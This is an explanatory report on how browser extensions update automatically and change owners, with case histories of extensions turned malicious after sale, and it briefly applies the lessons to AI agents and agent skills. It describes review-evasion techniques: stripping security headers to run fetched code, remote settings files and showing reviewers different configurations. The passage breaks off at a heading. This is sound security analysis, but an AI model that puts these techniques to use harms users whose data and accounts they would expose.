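# Automatic updates and changes of ownership: the browser-extension record and its lessons for AI agents

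## What an automatic update asks users to trust

An automatic update is a new version of a program that installs itself on a user's machine, usually without the user doing anything. It arrives through what is called the update channel. The publisher, meaning the person or company whose account or key can release new versions, can use this channel to change what the program does on every machine that runs it. A publisher can sell that power or have it stolen, and both have happened to browser extensions repeatedly and in public. That makes extensions sensible to study before AI agents, which are newer, also change after installation, and often have wider access.

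### Extensions, permissions and stores

A browser extension is a small program that users install to add a feature to a web browser such as Chrome, Edge or Firefox. Common examples include ad blockers, password managers and shopping assistants. *Two Heads are Better Than One*, a 2026 comparison of the Chrome and Edge stores by Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, describes how extensions are usually built. The package contains ordinary web code and a manifest, a file that lists the extension's parts and the permissions it needs. A background script responds to events in the browser. Content scripts run inside the web pages the user opens and can read and alter their content.

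A permission is a power that the user has granted to the software. Chrome turns some of the manifest's requests into warnings, which the user has to accept. Google's *Declare permissions and warn users* gives the warning for access to every site as "Read and change all your data on the websites you visit". This is literally accurate. After a customer logs in to a bank, the bank sends pages to the browser in readable form, and an extension with access to the site can read the same balance and messages as the customer. Google's *Chrome Web Store review process* lists scraping data from banking websites and harvesting credentials among the possible abuses of this access.

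*Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret*, a 2025 paper on browser logins, describes how a malicious extension can copy a password from the page or, if it holds a permission called webRequest, take it from the outgoing request. The paper also explains that a malicious extension cannot open a password manager's own store, because the browser keeps extensions apart, so it has to wait until the manager fills a password into a page.

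An extension's power to change pages matters as much as its power to read them. In 2020, the website of Blue Shield of California, a health insurer, began serving code that several security products flagged as malicious. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported that investigators traced the code to an extension on the computer of an employee who had edited the site. More recently, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found 18 extensions posing as AI productivity tools. One watched emails as users composed them, another intercepted prompts to ChatGPT, and a third stole passwords.

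The warnings are a rough guide to all this. Google's *Permissions*, the full list for Chrome, shows no warning of its own for the cookies permission, although cookies can hold the data that keeps a user logged in. (An extension also needs access to the site concerned before that permission is of any use, and site access does trigger a warning.)

Most people get extensions from a store run by the browser's maker. Publishers submit versions to the store, and users find, install and update extensions through it. Chaudhry and colleagues put the Chrome Web Store at nearly 200,000 active extensions in December 2025, compared with fewer than 57,000 for Firefox and under 28,000 for Edge. The browser's maker also polices what its store distributes. According to Google's *Chrome Web Store curation and reviews*, Google automatically reviews each new submission and regularly reviews higher-risk items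 manually. It can remove an extension from the store and, in severe cases, disable it in users' browsers.

### One decision, many versions

Users judge an extension once, when they install it. They look at the description and perhaps the ratings, then accept the warning. The permission they grant covers every later version and every later owner. The Hacker News (2026) reported that QuickLens, a Chrome extension with 7,000 users, changed owner on 1 February 2026 and delivered malicious code to its existing users from 17 February.

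John Tuckner, who founded the extension-security company Secure Annex, tested what such a takeover requires. He bought an extension named "Website Blocker" for $50 and paid a $5 fee to transfer it to his own Chrome Web Store account. He then submitted an update, and hours later his code was running in users' browsers. As a joke, the update redirected one web address to a Rick Astley video. Chrome did not prompt users to approve it, because Chrome does so only when a new version requests new permissions, and this one used a permission the extension already had. In CyberScoop's *Browser extension sales, updates pose hidden threat to enterprises*, Tuckner said that the same permission would have let him send people from a Microsoft login page to a fake one, and that it is "absolutely impossible" for users to know when an extension changes hands.

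Tuckner sells protection against this, so he has an interest in the problem looking large, but his experiment is hard to dispute. Chrome's warning for the permission he used, declarativeNetRequest, is "Block content on any page". Someone installing a website blocker would expect that warning, and would probably not read it as consent to being redirected by a stranger.

Permissions still help to limit what malware can do if it compromises an extension, which Google's *Declare permissions* gives as one of their purposes. Someone who buys an extension that works on a single recipe site gets access to only that site, unless users agree to a wider request. The protection is weaker when the original publisher asked for broad access, as many do because their extensions' legitimate functions require it. An ad blocker, for example, needs to read pages to block many ads.

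Users who install an extension that updates automatically are trusting the publisher's future conduct, the security of the publisher's account, and anyone to whom the publisher might later sell the extension. They have some evidence about the current code but almost none about any of these.

### Why updates install themselves

Asking the user before every update is an imperfect remedy, because people who have to install updates by hand often don't. *Security Implications of User Non-compliance Behavior to Software Updates* (Tamanna, Anwar and Stephens, 2024) describes failure to install updates as a widespread problem that leaves machines open to attack through flaws the software's maker has already fixed.

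Organisations with paid technical staff also struggle to fix flaws quickly. Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches looked at how more than 13,000 organisations handled the critical flaws in a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using. The organisations fully fixed 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Over roughly the same period, the share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw rose from 20% to 31%, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*.

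Verizon says AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours, according to a statement quoted in IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Speed matters partly because publishing a fix can itself help attackers. Chrome's code is largely public, so anyone can study a fix and work out the flaw, and users remain exposed until the new version reaches them. In *Fresher features, faster fixes*, Mason and Ravichandran (2026) cite shortening the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it to users as a reason for Chrome's move in September 2026 from a release every four weeks to one every two. They add that automated AI tools are finding more flaws, so there are more fixes to ship.

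European Union lawmakers also favor automatic security updates. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires digital products, where applicable, to install them by default. Users must have an easy way to opt out and an option to postpone, according to the clause as reproduced by Danish Standards.

None of these figures is about extensions. Verizon measured organisations and many kinds of software, and a flaw in a company's mail server is usually worth more to an attacker than a flaw in a tab manager. But extensions do contain flaws that outsiders can exploit, and it seems unlikely that home users would update a dozen extensions more promptly than IT departments patch their servers. The case for delivering security fixes automatically is strong, but it is weaker for everything else delivered the same way. Chrome's automatic updates carry new features as well as security fixes, according to Google's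 *The Chrome Extension update lifecycle*, and a user who accepts the fixes also gets whatever else the publisher has put in the package.

### Three routes to a harmful update

*A buyer takes control.* The publisher transfers the extension, with its users, to someone who then misuses it. An author who has lost interest in a free extension may welcome any offer for it, even if people still use it. In 2021 the tracking site chrome-stats.com covered more than 150,000 extensions, and KrebsOnSecurity (2021) reported that over 100,000 of them were effectively abandoned or had gone more than two years without an update.

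*A thief takes control.* In an account hijack, someone gains the power to publish without the publisher's consent, for instance by breaking into the publisher's store account. The immediate effect on users can be the same as that of a sale, but the publisher is also a victim and has good reason to raise the alarm and release a clean version, whereas a sale leaves no one in that position.

*The original publisher turns.* The same publisher keeps the account but starts releasing harmful code. One example is "DeepSeek AI | Free AI Assistant", an extension that traded on the Chinese AI company's name. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) reports that versions 0.0.1 and 0.0.2 were harmless and that version 3.0.1 added a connection to an attacker's server. In cases like this, the publisher may have planned the switch from the start. The user's position is the same either way, because the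 code was harmless when they judged it.

KrebsOnSecurity noted in 2020 that extension makers sometimes lease their users to advertising firms instead of selling outright. An outsider pays, as in a sale, but the publisher keeps the account and releases the outsider's code itself, so this belongs with the cases of publishers who turn against their users.

A defence against one route of attack may do nothing about another. Tuckner, in *Socket Now Protects the Microsoft Edge Extension Ecosystem*, describes 19 malicious extensions that researchers at Socket, a security company, linked to the same malware in 2026. The attackers had bought five of them from legitimate developers. They had built the other 14 themselves, published them without malware, and added it once people had installed them. Stores do not currently notify users every time an extension changes owner, and doing so would have helped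 with five of these at most. The figures are Socket's own count from one campaign, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

### Integrity and provenance

Much of the technical work on safe updates aims at two properties, integrity and provenance. Integrity means users receive exactly the code the authorised party released. Provenance is evidence of who made the software, from what source and by what process.

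Suppose Ana writes an extension called Tidy Tabs, which can read every site, and releases version 1.4. Her computer runs the package through a hash function, which reduces any file to a short fingerprint, and signs the fingerprint with a private key that only Ana holds. The user's browser has the matching public key, so it can recalculate the fingerprint from the file it received and check it against Ana's signature. This integrity check fails if anyone has altered even one character on the way, and the browser then rejects the file. To show provenance, Ana might attach a signed record that a particular build service produced version 1.4 from a particular state of her public source code.

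Now Ana sells Tidy Tabs to Boris and hands over the key. Boris adds ten lines that copy every password a user types, signs the result and releases it as version 1.5. The fingerprint matches, the signature is valid, and every browser installs the update. The check has worked correctly, because Boris is the authorised party and users have received exactly what he released. His provenance record could also be accurate. It might show that the source code had moved to a new address, which would give a careful reader a reason to look closer, but it would not show whether the ten lines were harmful.

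A thief with a copy of Ana's key would pass the same check. In that case integrity would have failed, because Ana would not have authorised the update, but the browser checks the key and cannot check who is using it.

People who write standards for this field know about the gap. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a set of industry-agreed guidelines for protecting software on its way from producer to user. It treats a source code change as an integrity threat if the change departs from the producer's intent. Once Boris is the producer, a change he makes to steal passwords matches that intent. An early draft, SLSA's *Source integrity threats*, put deliberate bad code from a producer out of scope and called trust in the producer "an important but separate property from integrity". Its example was the author of a popular extension selling the rights. Later wording lists the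 hostile producer as a threat, but one that SLSA cannot directly mitigate.

### Where AI agents come in

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses and carries out actions through tools. An agent asked to arrange a trip might search for flights, read the user's calendar, fill in a booking form and email the itinerary to a colleague, with little or no supervision between steps. Its behaviour depends on several parts that can change after installation, including the model, its instructions and any add-ons.

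An agent may have access to a mailbox, a folder of documents, saved passwords and a command line, so a hostile update to it would reach well beyond the browser pages that an extension can see. The user also expects the agent to act unattended, which makes harmful actions harder to distinguish from ordinary work. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a user who approves a skill, a downloadable folder of instructions and scripts for an agent, allows it to read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again.

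## How a new version reaches an installed browser extension

Tuckner's test update was running in other people's browsers a few hours after he submitted it. Updates to every extension in the Chrome Web Store follow the same process, so this section uses version 1.5 of Tidy Tabs, the invented extension that Ana sold to Boris, as an example.

### From upload to publication

Boris logs in to the developer dashboard, the website where publishers manage their extensions. He uploads a zip file containing all of the extension's files, including unchanged ones, with a higher version number than the last. Since August 2026, the store has run automatic tests on upload to confirm that the package installs on every platform Chrome supports, as Bay explains in *Chrome Web Store updates* (2026). Boris then submits the version for review. Existing users see no change until the store publishes it, according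 to Google's *Update your Chrome Web Store item*.

Google says review usually takes a few days and at most a few weeks, though Tuckner's experience shows it can be much shorter. Review can take longer when the store is busy. In April 2026, Benz (2026) warned developers in *PSA* that a surge of new extensions was delaying approvals, and by August Bay reported that review was back to its normal pace. According to Google's *Skip review*, a publisher can ask to skip review for an update that changes only certain lists of content-blocking rules, which Google considers safe.

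Once the version passes, the store publishes it immediately unless Boris has chosen to release it himself. In that case he has 30 days to do so before he must submit it again.

### What the store's signature proves

Google's *Verified uploads in the Chrome Web Store* (2025) explains that, by default, the store manages an extension's signing key and signs each new package automatically. In the earlier example, when Ana owned Tidy Tabs, she instead signed each version with a key that only she held.

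Gromnitsky (2019) opened the package of one store extension, Google Dictionary, and found three signatures. One was made with the extension's own key, and another with a key that all extensions in the store share. Chrome derives an extension's ID, a string of 32 letters, from a hash of the extension's own key. The browser uses this ID to recognise version 1.5 as a new version of Tidy Tabs rather than a different program.

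The code that checks all this is public, because Chrome is built on the open-source project Chromium. The code in *crx_verifier.cc* requires a valid signature from the key behind the extension's ID. For packages from the store, it also requires one from a Google key whose fingerprint is written into the browser. The browser rejects a store package if either signature is missing or if anyone has altered the package since Google signed it.

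A valid signature therefore proves that the Chrome Web Store released this exact package under this ID, but not who uploaded it. In Chromium's description of the package format, the signatures cover the ID and the files, and there is no field for an author. When Ana transfers Tidy Tabs to Boris, the ID stays the same and Google keeps signing the packages, so the browser can't detect the change of owner. A thief who got into Ana's dashboard could also release an update without the browser detecting it, unless she had told the store to reject any upload not signed with her own key, an option Google introduced in May 2025.

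### From the store to the browser

Chrome requests the latest version number for each extension and downloads the package if that number is higher than the installed one, according to Google's *Auto update*. It checks when the browser starts and every few hours after that, according to Google's guide to the update cycle.

Chromium's source code sets the default interval between update checks at five hours. The extension updater varies each wait at random by up to 20% either way, so checks come four to six hours apart. It also checks for new versions of extensions that the user has switched off, so someone who switches an extension back on after a year may be running code that didn't exist when they switched it off.

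Chrome installs the downloaded version only when the extension is idle, meaning its background script has stopped and none of the extension's own pages, such as a settings page or side panel, are open. An extension can be idle even while its content scripts are running inside websites. A very busy extension may never become idle, in which case Google says the update waits until the browser restarts.

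An extension can also speed up its own updates. Its code can request an update check at any time, though Chrome limits how often, and it can reload the extension to install a version that Chrome has already downloaded. Boris could therefore release a harmless version whose code makes the next version install sooner.

Users see little of this. Riley (2025), in *Browser extensions update whenever they feel like it*, describes a colleague whose proxy extension kept switching itself off in Firefox, probably because updates were silently restarting it. Riley had to read Chromium's source code to find the five-hour interval. Google's guide to the update cycle dates only from September 2025, when a Google engineer posted it in reply to *Extension update process* (2025), Riley's question on a mailing list for extension developers.

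Firefox checks for updates less often, once every 24 hours by default, according to *Updating your extension* from Firefox's maker, Mozilla. Mozilla also signs every extension, including those that publishers distribute from their own websites. Its *Signing and distributing your add-on* says that each version must pass automated validation before signing, and that signing and publishing can take up to 24 hours, or longer if Mozilla selects the version for manual review. Staff can also review the code at any time afterwards, so some users may be running a version before anyone at Mozilla has read it.

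### How fast a version spreads

These intervals allow a rough estimate of how quickly a harmful version would spread. Suppose that every browser runs continuously and checks exactly every five hours, with random starting points. One fifth of the browsers will then check each hour, so 20% will have fetched the new version after one hour, 60% after three, and all of them after five.

Chrome's random variation changes only the end of this. Let T be the time between two checks, which is equally likely to be anything from four to six hours and averages five. The share of browsers that have checked within t hours of publication is

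share(t) = (1/5) × ∫₀ᵗ P(T > s) ds

where P(T > s) is the chance that an interval lasts longer than s hours. That chance is 1 up to four hours, so the first four hours are the same as before. It then falls steadily, reaching one half at five hours and zero at six. Between the fourth and fifth hours it averages 0.75, which gives (4 + 0.75) / 5, or 95%, after five hours. The last browsers check by the sixth.

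| Hours after publication | Chrome, every 5 hours exactly | Chrome, every 4 to 6 hours | Firefox, every 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% | 13% |
| 5 | 100% | 95% | 21% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 25% |

The Firefox column also assumes random starting points. In a small real-world check reported on Ctrl blog, only one of six Firefox installations had installed a security fix for the password manager LastPass about nine hours after its release. The model predicts about two, and a difference this small is unsurprising with only six machines.

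If 100,000 Chrome browsers were running Tidy Tabs continuously, 60,000 of them would have fetched Boris's version within three hours. Publishing a clean version at that point, or rolling back to an earlier one as Google allows, would not help them straight away, because a browser that has just checked for updates will normally not check again for at least four hours.

Real browsers depart from the model in several ways. Fetching a version isn't the same as running it, because Chrome still waits for the extension to be idle. An extension that reacts to every page load may not update until the user takes a break or restarts the browser. This slows fixes as well as attacks, and in principle a malicious version could keep itself busy to put off its own replacement. (Google can still disable it.)

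A closed browser doesn't fetch updates, so someone on holiday for two weeks gets the new version two weeks late. But Chrome checks for updates when it starts, so if Boris publishes at 8 a.m. and most of his users open their browsers at 9, most will fetch the new version soon after 9, much sooner than the five-hour cycle would suggest. The model also assumes that the store offers the version to everyone at once, but publishers of larger extensions can choose a gradual release.

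### When the browser asks again

If a new version requests a permission that triggers a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts it, according to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*. Firefox asks before it installs the new version, and Mozilla's *Requesting the right permissions* says that a user who refuses can keep using the old one. Firefox's approach looks better for consent, since refusing in Chrome means going without the extension, but the old version may contain flaws that the new one fixes. Before version 97 of Firefox, a flaw also let some extensions update themselves without showing the prompt, according to Launchpad's *CVE 2022-22754*.

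Boris's update triggers no prompt in either browser because Tidy Tabs already had permission to read and change every page. His ten lines for copying passwords need no other permission.

He could even add several permissions without Chrome prompting the user. As with cookies, Google's *Permissions list* shows no warning for scripting, which lets an extension insert code into pages, or for webRequest, which lets it monitor the requests that pages send. Chromium's *Extensions Security FAQ* defends this on the grounds that the two work only on sites the extension can already access, and the user has already seen a warning about those sites. That is reasonable for an extension limited to one recipe site, but when an extension can access every site, one warning, perhaps accepted years ago, covers all these powers everywhere.

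Other permissions do have warnings, but they add nothing for someone who has accepted access to all sites. The tabs permission normally triggers the warning "Read your browsing history", but Chrome omits it if the extension also requests access to all sites. The proxy permission lets an extension redirect the browser's traffic through another server, and the only warning Google lists for it is the one for access to all sites.

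Boris would run into a prompt if he wanted to manage downloads, read the full browsing history or communicate with other programs on the computer, because each of these has its own warning. The prompt does not protect what appears in web pages.

The prompt can also discourage publishers from asking for less access. In 2017, the developer of *Google search link fix*, a Firefox extension with access to all websites, reduced that access to a list of 193 Google domains. Firefox presented the shorter list to users as new permissions that they had to approve, and a complaint followed immediately, as the developer recounts in *Revisiting permission prompt for Firefox extensions* (2017). A publisher who requests full access at the start spares users these interruptions, but also gives any later owner broader access.

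### Remote configuration

Boris can change what Tidy Tabs does without releasing a new version. An extension can fetch a file from its publisher's server while it runs and adjust its behaviour accordingly, which is called remote configuration. One good reason to do this is that if a new feature starts crashing browsers, the publisher can switch it off within minutes instead of waiting for a review.

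Suppose Tidy Tabs has a feature that sends the text of open pages to a server, which suggests how to group them. A settings file on Boris's server controls whether the feature is on and where it sends the text. During review the feature is off and the address belongs to an ordinary grouping service. A month later Boris switches the feature on and changes the address to his own. He doesn't upload a new version, so there is no review, no signature and no wait for the extension to be idle. If Tidy Tabs fetches the file every ten minutes, every running copy has the new settings within ten minutes. His server could also send the new settings to some users and the old ones to anyone it identified as a reviewer.

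Extensions used to be able to load and run scripts from any address on the web, according to Google's *Deal with remote hosted code violations*. Reviewers might approve a nearly empty package whose real code arrived later and could change daily. Manifest V3, the current generation of Chrome's extension format, came with a ban on remotely hosted code. Google's *Additional Requirements for Manifest V3* requires an extension's logic to be inside its package, and reviewers must be able to work out everything it does from the submitted code.

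This was an improvement because Boris now has to put his ten lines in the package, where a reviewer might find them, instead of adding them after the review.

But the ban applies to code, and Google treats a settings file as data. The policy explicitly allows a remote file to determine which features are enabled, as long as all the logic for those features is in the package. Google's *Improve extension security* suggests such a file as a replacement for remotely hosted code. The feature in Tidy Tabs follows this pattern. Sending users' pages to Boris would break Google's rules on user data, but a reviewer reading the code would have to guess how he might later use the feature.

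The ban is also mostly a store policy, which the browser only partly enforces. Chrome's default settings block some common ways of running outside code, but the Chromium project says it is impossible to block an extension that contains its own interpreter. Such an extension might download a list reading "find the password box, copy its contents, send them to this address" and carry out each step using functions already in its package. The list is data, but it works as a program. Google's policy forbids this, but reviewers have to notice it, and a detailed settings file can be hard to tell from a simple program.

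Google also allows a few exceptions. Extensions made to run users' own scripts can do so only after the user turns on a developer setting. Extensions that use Chrome's debugging tools can run remote code while the browser shows a warning bar. Remote code can also run in sandboxed pages, which can't use the extension's privileges.

Manifest V3 did much less to restrict what code inside the package can do. Dark Reading's *Malicious Chrome Extensions Skate Past Google's Updated Security* reports that researchers at DEF CON 32, a 2024 hacker conference, demonstrated Manifest V3 extensions that steal cookies and browsing history and send users to pages that collect passwords. They also showed extensions taking live video from Google Meet and Zoom without special permissions.

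## Extensions turned harmful by a buyer or by their own publisher

Most browser extensions are free, and their developers have few ways to earn money from them. Chrome's store used to let developers charge for extensions, but Google announced in 2020 that it was ending this. Maintaining an extension takes more work as it gains users, who report bugs, ask for help and expect it to keep working when a website changes its layout. Companies know this and write to developers of popular extensions, offering to buy the extensions or to pay for including extra code.

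### What an extension is worth

Krebs on Security's *Is Your Browser Extension a Botnet Backdoor?* (2021) describes Infatica, a Singapore company that let its customers send web traffic through extension users' browsers, so that websites saw the user's internet address instead of the customer's. Infatica paid extension makers $15 to $45 a month for every 1,000 active users and looked for extensions with at least 50,000. An extension with 50,000 users would earn $750 to $2,250 a month. Infatica charged its customers from $360 a month for 40 gigabytes of traffic to $20,000 a month for 10,000 gigabytes. Krebs linked its code to at least three dozen extensions, one of which had once claimed nearly 1.4 million users.

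Hao Nguyen, the developer of ModHeader, tried both advertising and Infatica. More than 400,000 people used ModHeader to test websites, and supporting them was costing him more and more time and money. He added ads, users protested, and he removed them. He ignored several companies whose code would have let them insert whatever they liked into his extension. Infatica's code only routed traffic, and the deal would have paid at least $1,500 a month, so he gave it a try. Within days he had a string of bad reviews from people who didn't want strangers visiting porn sites through their browsers, and he took the code out again. (Even at Infatica's lowest rate, 400,000 active users would have earned $6,000 a month, so either he was being cautious or far fewer of his users counted as active.)

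A developer who sells an extension outright receives a single payment and no longer has to maintain it. In Labnol's *I Sold a Chrome Extension but it was a bad decision*, Amit Agarwal describes writing an extension for the news reader Feedly in about an hour and later receiving a four-figure offer for it, when it had more than 30,000 users. He searched for the buyer's name, found nothing, and sold anyway. A month later, the new owners released an update that turned links on every website into affiliate links, which earn a commission when someone buys through them. Google removed the extension after several newspapers reported the story.

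Many of these offers arrive by unsolicited email. One developer, writing on ericwbailey.website, analyzed such an email and called it "pure manipulation". He turned the offer down, but wondered whether he would still refuse if he were very poor. Developers also advertise extensions, together with their existing users, on marketplaces such as ExtensionHub. The developer of QuickLens, the search tool that turned harmful in February 2026, listed it there two days after publishing it, according to The Hacker News. It probably had few users by then, so he may have built it to sell.

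The price of an extension depends on what the buyer intends to do with it. At Infatica's rates, the 7,000 users QuickLens eventually had would have brought in $105 to $315 a month, and QuickLens was too small for Infatica to want. But someone who plans to empty cryptocurrency wallets might recover the purchase price from a single victim. A small user base therefore offers little protection against a bad buyer, especially when an extension can cost as little as the $50 Tuckner paid for his.

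### How the stores transfer an extension

To transfer a Chrome extension, the seller fills in a support form and then confirms the request from the original account. Google's *Chrome Web Store One Stop Support* requires the buyer to have a registered developer account, which costs $5, and the extension to be published and free of policy violations. The process can take up to seven days.

Google is strict about requiring access to the original account before it transfers an extension. In March 2026, a developer who had lost access to his account asked Google to move his extension to another account, offering the order number of his registration fee as proof of ownership. Patrick Kettner of the Chrome team replied that the developer had to recover the original account first (Doll Jay, 2026, *URGENT*). This makes it harder for a stranger to persuade Google to transfer someone else's extension,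 but it doesn't help when the owner is willing to sell.

The buyer inherits the extension's users and reputation. Existing users keep receiving updates, and the extension keeps its reviews and rating, according to a reply to Aleksei (2022), in *Question about owner change of the extension*. Kettner told CB (2024), in *Transferring Items to new Developer Account Questions*, that the creation date also stays the same, and that a transfer did not in itself affect the Featured badge, which Google gives to extensions it considers high-quality. Bay writes that Google is ending the badge later in 2026 and will base ratings more on recent reviews. That should shorten how long a new owner benefits from the old owner's reputation, although reviews only get worse after users notice a problem.

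Sellers of Chrome extensions can also avoid the form. Google's *Share ownership* explains that a publisher account can have several members and that any admin can manage the others. A seller could invite the buyer as an admin and then leave. The extension would stay under the same publisher account, but the buyer would control its updates.

Microsoft's procedure for Edge involves more checking. The current owner emails Microsoft the reason for the transfer and both parties' details, and Microsoft asks each party to confirm. Microsoft says this typically takes about three weeks. However, the store keeps showing the previous owner's name, description and privacy policy until the new owner publishes an update. Even a user who checked the listing every day would not see the new owner's name until that owner's first version was ready to install.

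Firefox has the simplest process. The owner adds the buyer's email address to the list of authors and deletes their own, and Mozilla's *Add-on ownership* says that nobody needs to contact Mozilla.

As of March 2024, browsers did not tell users when an extension changed owners, according to Chipp.in, which recommended a separate extension that monitors store listings for such changes. Google's *Chrome Web Store policy updates* has since required developers to tell users if they change how they handle data after installation, but this duty concerns data handling rather than ownership. The new rules took effect on 1 August 2026, CyberInsider reported. They require a buyer who starts collecting browsing histories to disclose it, though a buyer who intends to steal passwords will presumably not comply.

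### Particle, Nano and The Great Suspender

Particle was a Chrome extension for customising YouTube. By 2017 its developer was short of time, and a new YouTube layout meant rewriting the extension from scratch. A company offered either to run ads in the extension or to buy it. The developer researched the company, found no warning signs, and asked the company to inform users in advance and to leave any unrelated new features off by default (Sophos, 2017).

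The developer announced the sale on 11 July. The same day, Particle requested two more permissions from its users, to read and change data on the websites they visited and to manage their apps, extensions and themes. It had become adware, software that inserts advertising. The developer wrote that the new owner did warn users about the changes, though "not how I wanted". The buyer had given one hint before the sale, by asking whether Particle had a function for collecting user data. Sophos reasonably questions why an extension that changes how YouTube looks would need one.

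The buyers of Nano Adblocker and Nano Defender took over extensions that already had broad access, as ad blockers usually do. Hugo Xu, who maintained both, announced in early October 2020 that he no longer had time for them and had sold the Chrome versions. Together they had about 300,000 installations, according to Creative Collaboration's *Adblockers installed 300,000 times are malicious and should be removed now* (2020). Xu's notice on the code-hosting site GitHub warned that the store listings were "no longer under my control" (BornCity, 2020), but only people who followed the project there were likely to see it.

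About 13 days after the announcement, Raymond Hill reported that the new owners had added malicious code. Hill develops uBlock Origin, the ad blocker on which Nano Adblocker was based, so he was unusually well placed to spot a change. The new code checked whether the user had opened the browser's developer tools, which can show what an extension is doing, and sent the result to a server. It also uploaded browsing data from websites on a list that the owners could change remotely. The symptom most users noticed was their browsers liking Instagram posts on their own, more than 200 in one case.

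Google removed both extensions. Firefox users were not affected because a different developer maintained the Firefox version, which was not part of the sale, as gHacks' *Time to remove Nano Adblocker and Defender from your browsers (except Firefox)* explains.

The Great Suspender was much bigger, with about two million users, and its new owner waited longer to act. The extension saved memory by suspending unused browser tabs. Its creator, Dean Oemcke, sold it in June 2020 without naming the buyer. Nothing happened until October, when the new owner released version 7.1.8.

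In *Malware in open-source web extensions*, McConnell (2021) describes looking for a list of changes in the new version and finding people on GitHub saying that the release didn't match the public source code. The extension was loading a script from a site whose name resembled that of Open Web Analytics, a legitimate tool for measuring traffic. According to CNCF's *The Great Suspender*, someone had set up the site at the same time as the update, and it served a different script from the real tool's. Anyone who opened the script's address directly got the harmless original, which made it hard to establish exactly what the extension did. One analyst believed it intercepted every browser request, and McConnell feared it was collecting passwords, but nobody proved either.

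About a month later, after Edge had begun to flag the extension as malware, the owner released version 7.1.9, which removed the suspicious code but kept the same permissions. McConnell writes that most users never received it, apparently because the earlier version had turned off automatic updates. Google forcibly removed the extension from browsers on 4 February 2021, about four months after the harmful release, and many people lost their suspended tabs. McConnell's explanation for the delay is that people who discovered the problem complained, perhaps reported it to Google, replaced the extension and then stopped following the discussion because they were safe.

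A similar sale led to the Blue Shield of California case. The extension on the employee's computer was Page Ruler, which measures things on web pages and had about 400,000 downloads. KrebsOnSecurity reported in March 2020 that its original developer had sold it a few years earlier and that it was still in the Chrome store, even though several people had recently blamed it for spreading malicious code. The extension detected when users were typing into website editors such as WordPress and silently added a line of code to what they wrote.

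### QuickLens and ShotBird

The owners of The Great Suspender loaded their code from a server, which Manifest V3 now forbids. A later buyer got around this ban with QuickLens, a tool for searching images with Google Lens. In February 2026 ownership passed to LLC Quick Lens, a company with no verifiable online presence, according to HEAL Security's *Pixel Perfect Extension Abuse Enables Covert Script Injection and Security Header Removal*, a summary of research by Annex Security. The harmful version, 5.8, followed 16 days later.

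Version 5.8 still searched images, but it also removed the security headers from every page the user opened. Websites use these headers to give the browser instructions, such as refusing scripts from unknown sources. Every five minutes the extension requested new code from a server and stored it as text. On each page it then created an invisible image and set the stored text to run as code when the image loaded. The browser ran the code because the security headers were gone. Tuckner pointed out that anyone reading the package would have found only a function that creates images.

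The code that arrived this way displayed fake Google update notices and tried to steal the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. It also copied Gmail messages and whatever people typed into login and payment forms, according to *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Deliver Malware, Steal Crypto Wallets* (Underhill, 2026). Google removed QuickLens from the store and disabled it in users' browsers. Annex had first noticed the extension in October 2025, when it came up for sale.

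It is unclear how much warning users had. The update added two permissions, webRequest and one for altering network requests, and HEAL Security writes that most users saw an ordinary permission prompt. But Google lists no warning for webRequest, so a prompt must have come from something else in the package. If a prompt did appear, Chrome would have disabled the extension until the user accepted, and fewer than 7,000 people would have run the new code.

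ShotBird, a screenshot tool by the same developer, had only about 800 users. It probably changed hands between December 2025 and February 2026. According to monxresearch-sec's *From a Sophisticated Browser-Extension Supply-Chain Compromise to a VibeCoded Twist* (2026), the researcher found the malware because the attackers had left debug logging on, so messages such as "Update button clicked" began to appear in Chrome's developer console on every website.

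ShotBird recorded what people typed into forms and showed them a fake Chrome update. On Windows, the download contained Google's signed Chrome installer and a second program that fetched more malware. Logs from one computer record the second program running on 5 March. The researcher reported ShotBird to Google on 7 and 8 March, and by 9 March it was no longer available. The researcher attributes both extensions to the same group because their servers worked the same way.

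### How long buyers wait

LayerX, a browser-security company, traced eight more Chrome extensions that turned harmful after a change of owner. It dated the ownership changes from historical store records. Each extension began to download a settings file, typically every five minutes, that specified which websites to alter and what to insert. The owner could then replace a bank's login form, for example. The table combines these cases with QuickLens.

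| Extension | Installations | Change of owner | Harmful version | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InteractiveFics | 3,000 | 21 Sep 2025 | 25 Sep 2025 | 4 |
| PhotoExpress Editor | 5,000 | 19 Jul 2025 | 30 Jul 2025 | 11 |
| PaperPanda | 100,000 | 25 Sep 2024 | 11 Oct 2024 | 16 |
| QuickLens | 7,000 | 1 Feb 2026 | 17 Feb 2026 | 16 |
| SnapConnect for Chrome | 2,000 | 19 Jul 2025 | 16 Aug 2025 | 28 |
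| Internet Archive Saver | 2,000 | 19 Jul 2025 | 22 Aug 2025 | 34 |
| Extension Canva for Chrome | 1,000 | 23 Jul 2025 | 27 Aug 2025 | 35 |
| Vytal | 40,000 | 13 Dec 2024 | 7 Feb 2025 | 56 |
| CapCut Video Editor & Downloader | 6,000 | 14 Apr 2025 | 26 Aug 2025 | 134 |

These nine extensions turned harmful a median of 28 days after they changed owners. Someone who inspected each one a week after the change would have found nothing wrong with eight of them, and after a month would still have found nothing wrong with four.

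LayerX also found that, in all eight cases, the attackers registered the web addresses that the extensions contacted between 2 and 11 days before releasing the harmful version. The owner of the CapCut extension, for instance, held it for 130 days before registering an address, then released the harmful version four days later. So the long waits probably don't reflect technical difficulty. The owner may have been waiting for attention to fade, or may have had other extensions to deal with first. Three of the eight changed owners on the same day, 19 July 2025, and turned harmful one after another over the following five weeks.

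The code was so similar across the eight extensions that LayerX suspects a single developer or a criminal service that sells a ready-made kit, so they are not eight independent observations of how buyers behave. PaperPanda alone accounts for 100,000 of the 159,000 installations, and LayerX does not estimate how many of those users lost anything.

### A buyer who added advertising

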